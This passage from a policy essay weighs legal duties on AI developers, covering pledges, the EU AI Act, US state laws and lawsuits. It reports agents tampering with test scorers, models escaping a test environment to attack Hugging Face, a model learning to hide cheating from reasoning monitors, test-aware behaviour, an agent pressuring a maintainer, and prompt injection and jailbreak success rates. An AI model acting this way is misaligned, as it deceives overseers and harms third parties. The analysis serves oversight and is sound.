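| US product liability law | Yes, but its reach over AI is unsettled | Result | Courts |

Most of these duties require developers to test their models, manage the risks they discover and publish an account of how they did so, and few prescribe anything a customer could find in the product.

### Three rounds of pledges

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), to report publicly on what the models can do, and to protect the models' weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

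Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the commitment on societal risks into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence that the company had done what the indicator describes.

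The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average across three indicators was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights closely may publish little about how it does so, because the details could help a thief, and it would then score zero. Some of the 11 also had little to guard. Wang and colleagues note that the commitment was a poor fit for companies that mostly don't develop models, and Meta was letting anyone download the weights of its main models. On the other hand, an indicator such as "advance AI safety research" is easy for a large laboratory to meet.

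The study also has no baseline, so its scores can't show what the promises changed. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and some of them were already red-teaming their models before July 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report what they did about each commitment six months after making it, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the commitment changed what the companies did.

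At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a framework defining the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. About a dozen companies have published a framework. Researchers have graded the contents of some of them, but nobody seems to have tested whether the companies follow them. An outsider would find that hard to test, because the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed it.

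The latest pledge followed an accident in which two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI confirmed the accident in July 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends), give their oversight staff enough authority to prevent hacking, accept outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review progress (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

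The September text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed some in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee.

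The dates are an improvement on 2023 because anyone will be able to see which companies are late. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract. Each company also chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards.

The US government also tests some models itself. An executive order of 2 June asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary. The White House settled the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The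 day before, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked the president to release them. Pre-release government testing is potentially the strongest check in any of these pledges, but outsiders can't tell whether developers have met the terms while they remain unpublished.

### What governments ask when they buy AI

Purchasing conditions have had little to do with the dangers the pledges address. In July 2025 a presidential order required US agencies to buy only language models that answer truthfully and without ideological bias. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget instructed agencies to write this condition into contracts and to obtain documents from the developer, such as its usage policy and a description of the model. The condition concerns a result, how the model answers, but there is no agreed test of neutrality,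 so agencies largely have to rely on what the developer tells them.

In the same month, Congress passed a defence act with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These provisions bind the agencies, and affect developers only through what the agencies then demand as buyers. In the EU, public bodies can choose to use model contract clauses for AI, which experts drafted with the Commission's support. No compliance figures appear to exist for any of these conditions.

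### The EU's AI Act

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

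A developer can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, the developer writes a safety framework, defines tiers of risk and explains to the EU's AI Office how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same duties under the Act but must show compliance another way.

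For the first year the AI Office could not enforce any of this. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is a small team for checking companies with thousands of engineers, although it has only a few developers to watch.

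The AI Office acted quickly, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). In September a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). No fine or recall appears to have followed. The Office may now know a good deal about which developers comply, but it has published no results.

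The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of the duty to report serious incidents, and accounts differ on how the EU learned of it. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. But Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI sent the notice after the blog post appeared, in which case the duty didn't give the EU early warning.

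An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed other parts of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. By March 2026, only eight member states had reportedly told the Commission which national office would be their contact point, a step due in August 2025. National authorities will do much of the enforcement of the high-risk rules, and they evidently need the extra time.

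The postponement mostly did not affect the one part of the Act that requires a visible feature. Since 2 August 2026, developers have had to make chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine, and to put a machine-readable mark in the images, sound, video and text their systems generate. Systems already on sale had until 2 December to add the mark. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a code of practice on marking. A researcher could measure compliance by generating a thousand images with each popular system and counting how many carry a detectable mark, much as testers can check a camera for a default password.

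### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53 has covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations since January 2026, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

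The duty to follow the framework matters most because it gives legal force to the kind of promise that companies made in Seoul. But each company still writes its own framework, and violations are easier to detect when it commits to precise thresholds than when it promises "appropriate measures". The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. California's penalties are also small. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is 0.01% of revenue per violation, compared with 3% in the EU. No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public yet.

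New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, and finds that all three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* similarly describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish a safety framework. Developers benefit because they can write one framework for several governments, but if published frameworks turn out to have little effect on models, most of these laws will have the same flaw.

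Another Californian law, SB 243, regulates companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be children to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. A tester could check the reminders in an afternoon, but judging whether the response to a suicidal user is adequate would take expertise and many trial conversations.

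Congress has passed no comparable law. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three pending proposals on frontier models would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

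The FRONTIER Act prescribes the least because it contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official, which suggests that developers may find it hard to decline the "voluntary" testing. Both bills would rely on independent organisations to verify models.

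The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. Models would have to meet government standards. The government could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, which no duty now in force does. The proposal has support from both parties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but it is still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Duball reported in September that President Trump still opposed federal legislation.

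None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, unlike two federal proposals from earlier in 2026. The Great American AI Act, a June draft, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The original FRONTIER Act of July aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

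### Suing the developer

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability law that would have let courts order a developer to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that the developer's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims who allege carelessness must therefore rely on each country's ordinary law. The EU's revised product liability directive could help chatbot users who suffer psychological harm, but it does not apply yet.

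In the United States, families have sued AI developers under existing product liability law. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot sued its maker, Character.AI, in 2024. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue, treating the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have also refused to apply Section 230, the law that protects websites from claims over what their users post, to chatbots. Without that protection, AI developers have a weaker defence than social media companies had.

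Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. The settlements compensate the families but leave open what makes a chatbot's design defective. No court appears to have issued a final judgment on that question, so developers know they may have to pay but not which precautions would protect them.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and private plaintiffs filed five complaints at around the same time (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three lawsuits that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI is also asking a Florida court to dismiss a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and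 had no duty to warn anybody (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Software makers use a similar argument when criminals exploit a flaw in their products.

These lawsuits offer some of the best evidence that an outside duty has changed an AI product. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his death. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Both changes were visible to users and addressed the harm the families had alleged. But the lawsuits were only one source of pressure, since the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 and California was about to enact SB 243. Nobody appears to have measured whether fewer young people came to harm afterwards. Americans for Responsible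 Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that the law still needs to impose a duty of care on chatbot makers, because companies can drop voluntary protections.

A model can harm people who have never used it. The operators and users of Hugging Face, for example, had not asked OpenAI's models to do anything. Duball reports that a proposed class action over the break-in alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law and argues that the company can't use the models' autonomy as a defence. California has barred that defence by statute since January 2026. The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act would go further and make developers nationwide liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

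If the class action reaches trial, the plaintiffs may also be able to show carelessness. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the break-in, and that executives had pressed for faster testing. Anthropic told prospective investors in September that it too might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that more autonomous models could do more harm. Companies routinely include such warnings when they sell shares, so this one is weak evidence that the prospect of lawsuits has changed how Anthropic builds its models.

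## How far does the software record carry over to AI safety?

Most duties on AI developers are too new to have a record of their own, so the case for them borrows from ordinary software. The security agencies did this in their joint guidance of 2023. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some changes in design reduce the harm a product does.
2. Outside duties can lead makers to adopt those changes.
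3. AI systems cause harm in ways similar enough to ordinary software that what worked there should work here.
4. Governments should therefore place design-stage duties on AI developers.

There is good evidence that a few design practices make software more secure. Android's memory flaws, for instance, fell by 84% as Google moved to memory-safe languages. The evidence that legal duties lead companies to design software better is much weaker, and a comparison with AI can't strengthen it.

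### Is there a Rust for AI behaviour?

Any software maker can adopt a memory-safe language and expect a whole type of flaw to become rare. AI developers know of no technique that does the same for a type of harmful behaviour.

The difference is clearest in indirect prompt injection, a weakness that resembles SQL injection. Suppose someone asks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks independently) to summarise a web page that includes the sentence "forward the user's emails to this address". The agent receives the request and the page as one stream of text, and may act on both. Prepared statements solve the equivalent problem for databases. An AI developer can label the web page as untrusted and train the model to ignore commands in it, but this protection depends on learned behaviour, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that gets past it.

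The security company Gray Swan tested many models against such attacks, and the results varied widely. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest. Attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, apparently within 15 attempts.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests has a similar limit. In November 2026 Gray Swan held a public competition in which 4,508 people tried to break models' safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, reports a success rate of 0.3% per attempt against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4% against the least resistant. At 0.3%, an attacker needs about 330 attempts on average, which is a minor obstacle unless the developer notices the attempts and closes the account.

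The tracker also measures how often agents cheat on tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
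| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The ranking near the top is uncertain because Claude Opus 5.5's error range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, so something about how developers build models must matter a great deal.

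A regulator can require prepared statements because people know what they are and what they prevent, but it can't write a similar rule for whatever produced OpenAI's 0.8%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of its choices were responsible, and OpenAI may not know either. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safe behaviour came from the early stages of training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text and then imitates chosen examples. The team had expected more to come from the later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Detailed rules for that later stage would have covered the wrong part of Gemini's training.

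The same experiment points to an advantage AI has over older software. A developer can repeat part of a model's training with one step left out and compare the results. Microsoft could not compare Windows Server 2003 with a version built without its secure process, because it never made one. Evidence about which design choices work could accumulate faster in AI if developers publish it.

Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating, but not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, but four models cheated more when told not to. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

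Developers can completely remove an agent's opportunity to do some kinds of harm by restricting its permissions. An agent without permission to send email can't forward anyone's messages, even if a web page contains instructions to do so. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using. If the system had let the agent delete only its own files, the same model could not have done this damage. Restricting permissions is the nearest AI equivalent of a memory-safe language, although it can also limit the useful work an agent does.

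### The penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In a small Google training run, which was not part of any product, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached this written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

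- Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the model's solutions associated with cheating became 26% more frequent.
- The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model cheated 100 times at the start of training and cheating rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did, unmentioned cases would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 of 100 to 46 of 126. Anyone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have concluded that training had made it far more honest.

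In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the difference between the runs. One small run is not much evidence, but it has a comparison group, which most evidence on secure software development lacks.

Ordinary software makers can also improve a measure without improving the product, for instance by signing an attestation form and changing nothing, but someone at the company has to decide to do that. Training adjusts a model towards whatever lowers the penalty. If hiding its cheating lowers the penalty more easily than behaving honestly does, the model may learn to hide it without anyone intending that. A legal duty to reduce the cheating that monitors detect could therefore make models harder to supervise.

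The accident does suggest a better rule, that developers should not train a model on the reasoning they use to monitor it. Google already avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, used the accident to explain why. An inspector could check compliance in the training records. A written policy would not be enough, because a company can break this rule by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such mistakes and argues that they make it harder to tell how well Anthropic's current models behave. The article also concedes that Anthropic did not rely much on monitoring reasoning for its safety claims, so protecting that reasoning had not been a top priority.

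### Can a regulator trust the tests?

A buffer overflow that a scanner finds before release will still be there afterwards unless somebody fixes it. A model's behaviour is less stable because it can depend on the situation, including whether the situation looks like a test.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment in which harmful and harmless requests came in different styles. The models learned to behave safely in test-like situations and unsafely elsewhere. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests, whereas a model can learn to behave differently in tests through flawed training. IBM's researchers designed their experiment to encourage this behaviour, so it shows that it can happen but not how often. Google takes the possibility seriously enough to check for deliberate underperformance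 when it assesses whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

Cheating distorts tests in the opposite direction. In Kouremetis's exercises, the models passed 41.5% of the time without a warning but solved only 26.1% honestly, so the pass rate would have greatly overstated their hacking ability. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, uses another AI model to search its test records for cheating, and treats the totals as lower bounds because it expects to miss some cases. NIST gives a similar caution about its own counts.

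A test also covers only what somebody has thought to measure. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful to a monitor. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark for measuring it did not exist yet. Testing should therefore continue after release, and the law would have to give testers access to models already on sale.

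Testing an AI model can itself cause harm, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have stayed isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. MOVEit, by contrast, could not have attacked anyone before its release. A duty that starts at release would come too late to prevent accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

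### Do duties explain why some models cheat less?

Gray Swan's results show that some models cheat more often than others, which supports the claim that design matters. They don't show that imposing duties on developers makes models safer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, yet the share of runs in which their models cheated ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. Among Google's models it ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, even though the same laws apply to all of them.

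Newer models from the same company generally did better, and some of the best came out after the EU gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. But developers also have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, since a customer whose agent deletes a colleague's file will notice and may switch to a competitor. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning after looking at how the training data was teaching its models to act. No regulator appears to have ordered the pause.

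This commercial pressure is weaker when the people harmed are not the customers, as in the MOVEit breach. Few customers would pay more for a chatbot because it is better at refusing to help other people make chemical weapons. The economic case for a duty imposed from outside is therefore much stronger here than for everyday cheating. In Gray Swan's tests of this safeguard, a single attempt to get past it succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

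Researchers could test whether such a duty works by comparing, in the same models, behaviour that a law covers with behaviour that it doesn't. If a law required stronger safeguards against chemical misuse but didn't cover flattery, they could track both before and after it took effect. Gray Swan measures both and keeps its test questions private, so developers can't easily train models on the answers. Testing has to start before the law takes effect, because developers withdraw old models and nobody can test them afterwards.

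### What makes AI easier or harder to supervise

A software maker can usually repair a flaw after release, but some AI harms might be irreparable, such as an epidemic that began with a model's help. The difference is partly one of scale. Progress could not recover the files that Clop copied in the MOVEit breach either, but nobody is known to have died from it, and the organisations involved survived and went to court over it. Most of software security has worked by waiting for accidents and then correcting their causes, an approach that becomes much less attractive if a single accident could be many times worse.

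In other respects AI developers are easier to supervise than software makers. Only a few developers work at the frontier, so a regulator can identify each of them, while the Cyber Resilience Act applies to every small company that sells connected appliances in Europe. Most frontier models also run on the developer's own servers or a cloud company's, so the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also correct a model for all users at once, whereas each MOVEit customer had to install the patch itself.

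None of this helps once people can download a model's weights. The developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them, and users can remove safeguards by training the model further. A duty on these developers can therefore only work before release. The four models with downloadable weights in Gray Swan's table each cheated in at least 16.6% of runs.

Fast updates also make supervision harder. Gray Swan's four newest reports, on models from Google and OpenAI, are dated between 12 and 18 November 2026. A yearly audit of a particular model would often describe one that the company had already replaced. Auditors would do better to examine how a company trains and tests its models in general, but that approach has the old weakness of process rules, which is that nobody has shown which processes work.

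The small number of AI developers also limits research. Zahan and Williams could compare 146,951 JavaScript packages, but half a dozen companies are too few for much statistical analysis.

### Where the software rules apply directly

AI systems are software, so part of the record applies to them directly. The program around a model stores passwords, calls databases and accepts files from strangers. A thief who steals a model's weights will probably exploit the same kinds of flaws used to steal other data. An AI company that builds a database command from a visitor's text has made the mistake behind the MOVEit breach.

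The Hugging Face break-in was partly an ordinary security failure because the models, whatever their inclinations, got out of an environment that was supposed to be offline. A company that tests hacking tools has to isolate them, and engineers know a good deal about how to do that. Google's safety report includes a section on "AI control", which means measures that limit the damage a model can do even if it misbehaves. Regulators could require isolation and control measures without first settling how to give a model good intentions.

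Existing laws cover some AI systems. An AI agent that people install on their computers would probably count as a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, but a chatbot they use only through a browser probably would not. That gap matters more for AI than for most software because so many people use AI through a browser.

### Six possible duties

Proposals for regulating AI developers mostly combine six requirements. These differ in how precisely a law can state them, how easily an outsider can check them, and how much the software record supports them.

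| Duty | How precise? | How could an outsider check? | Support from the software record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe defaults | Very, if the law names the setting | Try the product | Good for the practice, limited for the duty |
| Incident reporting | Fairly, once the law defines an incident | Compare company reports with public ones | Untested as a way to reduce harm |
| Published safety plan | Barely, because the company writes it | See that it exists; compliance is harder to check | Weak |
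| Tests before release | Fairly, if the law names the tests | Repeat them, given access | Good for finding flaws, unknown for the duty |
| Outside audit | As precise as the standard the auditor applies | Read the findings, if public | Almost none |
| General duty of care | Barely | Sue after harm has occurred | Theory only |

The case for safe defaults is the strongest. Organisations that expose less of their software to attackers make fewer insurance claims, and compliance with the British ban on default passwords is easy to check, though nobody knows how much the ban achieved. A law could require AI agents to ask before they send money, publish anything in a user's name or delete files they did not create, and a tester could check this in an afternoon. But agents might ask so often that people approve requests without reading them.

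Mandatory incident reporting would mainly help governments learn, and voluntary reports leave them much to learn. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and rates 121 of them (3.4%) severe. The complaints are unverified, an AI model sorted them, and they came from programming sites, where most posters are presumably programmers. Nobody can turn them into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents performed, a number that a reporting duty could require developers to supply.

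Such a duty also has to apply to the right company. Anthropic (2026) describes how an agent built on the OpenClaw software offered code to matplotlib, a free charting library. When a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack to pressure the volunteer into accepting it. The company that trained the model may not have known about the attack. The person running the agent might have, but laws on frontier developers don't apply to that person.

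A published safety plan lets outsiders notice what is missing. Cheng observed in November 2026 that Anthropic's public roadmap of its safety priorities had no goal for alignment. But publishing the roadmap did not require Anthropic to add one. Britain's rule on support periods has the same weakness.

Tests before release are worth requiring because, like fuzzing, they find real problems that developers can then fix. Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one, so regulators should treat a pass as a sign that the test found no problem, not as proof of safety.

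Outside audits would provide the checking that the American pledge and attestation form lacked, but independent assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act has no results yet. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient with their customers. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private tests to the same developers it ranks. An auditor that an AI developer hires and can replace has a stronger reason to be lenient. A regulator would reduce that pressure if it chose the auditor and published the findings.

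A general duty of care covers dangers that legislators haven't anticipated, which is valuable in a field that changes so quickly. But it gives developers little idea of what to do, and it is enforced only through lawsuits. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that makers of physical goods also used to disclaim liability in contracts, until courts invalidated those disclaimers. A duty of care for AI would need the same protection, or developers would disclaim it in their terms of service.

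Even a well-designed duty of care has limits. A strong supporter of liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, warns that it can't make companies do as much safety research as society would want, because a discovery that makes all models safer also benefits competitors who didn't pay for it. Liability also can't deter a developer from risking harm far beyond what it could ever pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* therefore proposes punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. To deter developers, these damages would have to be awarded after smaller accidents, while the company still had money. The Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious candidate, because the loss seems modest compared with the harm the same failure might cause next time.

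Insurers might turn a vague duty into practical requirements, but for now many are withdrawing from AI coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more hopeful, and credits cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. But multi-factor authentication was the least effective of the eleven measures in the Marsh study of insurance claims, which makes the precedent less encouraging.

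California's legislature has tried both liability and reporting requirements. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that SB 1047 focused on assigning liability for harm. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which relies on reporting instead.

### Acting before the evidence arrives

The best argument for imposing duties now is that waiting for proof could cost much more than the duties would. Suppose the duties cost developers $500 million a year and the disaster they are meant to prevent would cost $1 trillion. The duties are worth their cost if they lower the yearly chance of that disaster by at least 0.05 percentage points (0.5 billion ÷ 1,000 billion). No study could detect so small a change in the risk of something that has never happened, so a government that insisted on evidence of fewer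 disasters would have to wait until several had occurred.

The slow pace of learning in software security strengthens this argument. It took more than two decades to learn which practices prevent which flaws, and the EU won't know how its liability directive works until about 2030. AI developers replace their models every few months, so proof that arrives after five years may concern systems that nobody uses anymore.

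But the calculation would justify almost any duty, including a useless one, because nobody can tell a reduction of 0.05 percentage points from none. It also leaves out any harm a duty might do beyond its cost. Google's accident shows that a well-meant penalty can make a model's misbehaviour harder to see, and a government that wrote such a penalty into law might take years to remove it.

Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to adopt duties that are cheap, easy to withdraw and likely to produce evidence. Incident reporting and access for outside testers fit that description well, but a requirement to use a particular training method does not. The American attestation form was also cheap and easy to withdraw, but it produced no evidence.

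### Should society prepare instead?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put less weight on the model and more on the world around it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, making some models behave well can't be enough, because somebody will use another. They favour many defences, with alignment as only one of them. They argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected and "must become central".

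Resilience has a practical advantage over any duty on developers because defenders don't need to know who or what is attacking. A hospital that limits what outsiders can reach on its network is better protected whether the attacker is an AI agent developed in California, a downloaded model with its safeguards removed or a human criminal. Some of the best evidence on losses from insecure software also concerns such measures.

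The article by Kapoor and colleagues announces a new research organisation, so it sets out an agenda and doesn't test whether resilience reduces harm from AI. Relying mainly on resilience would also return to users much of the burden that the 2023 American strategy tried to lift from them. A small hospital can't defend itself as well as OpenAI can restrain its own models. Even a well-prepared society would struggle to absorb some harms, such as a new epidemic.

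Governments can do both, and Kapoor and colleagues don't ask them to choose. Secure-by-design duties on ordinary software also build resilience against AI attacks. For example, prepared statements protect a file-transfer program equally well whether the attacker is a member of Clop or an AI agent.
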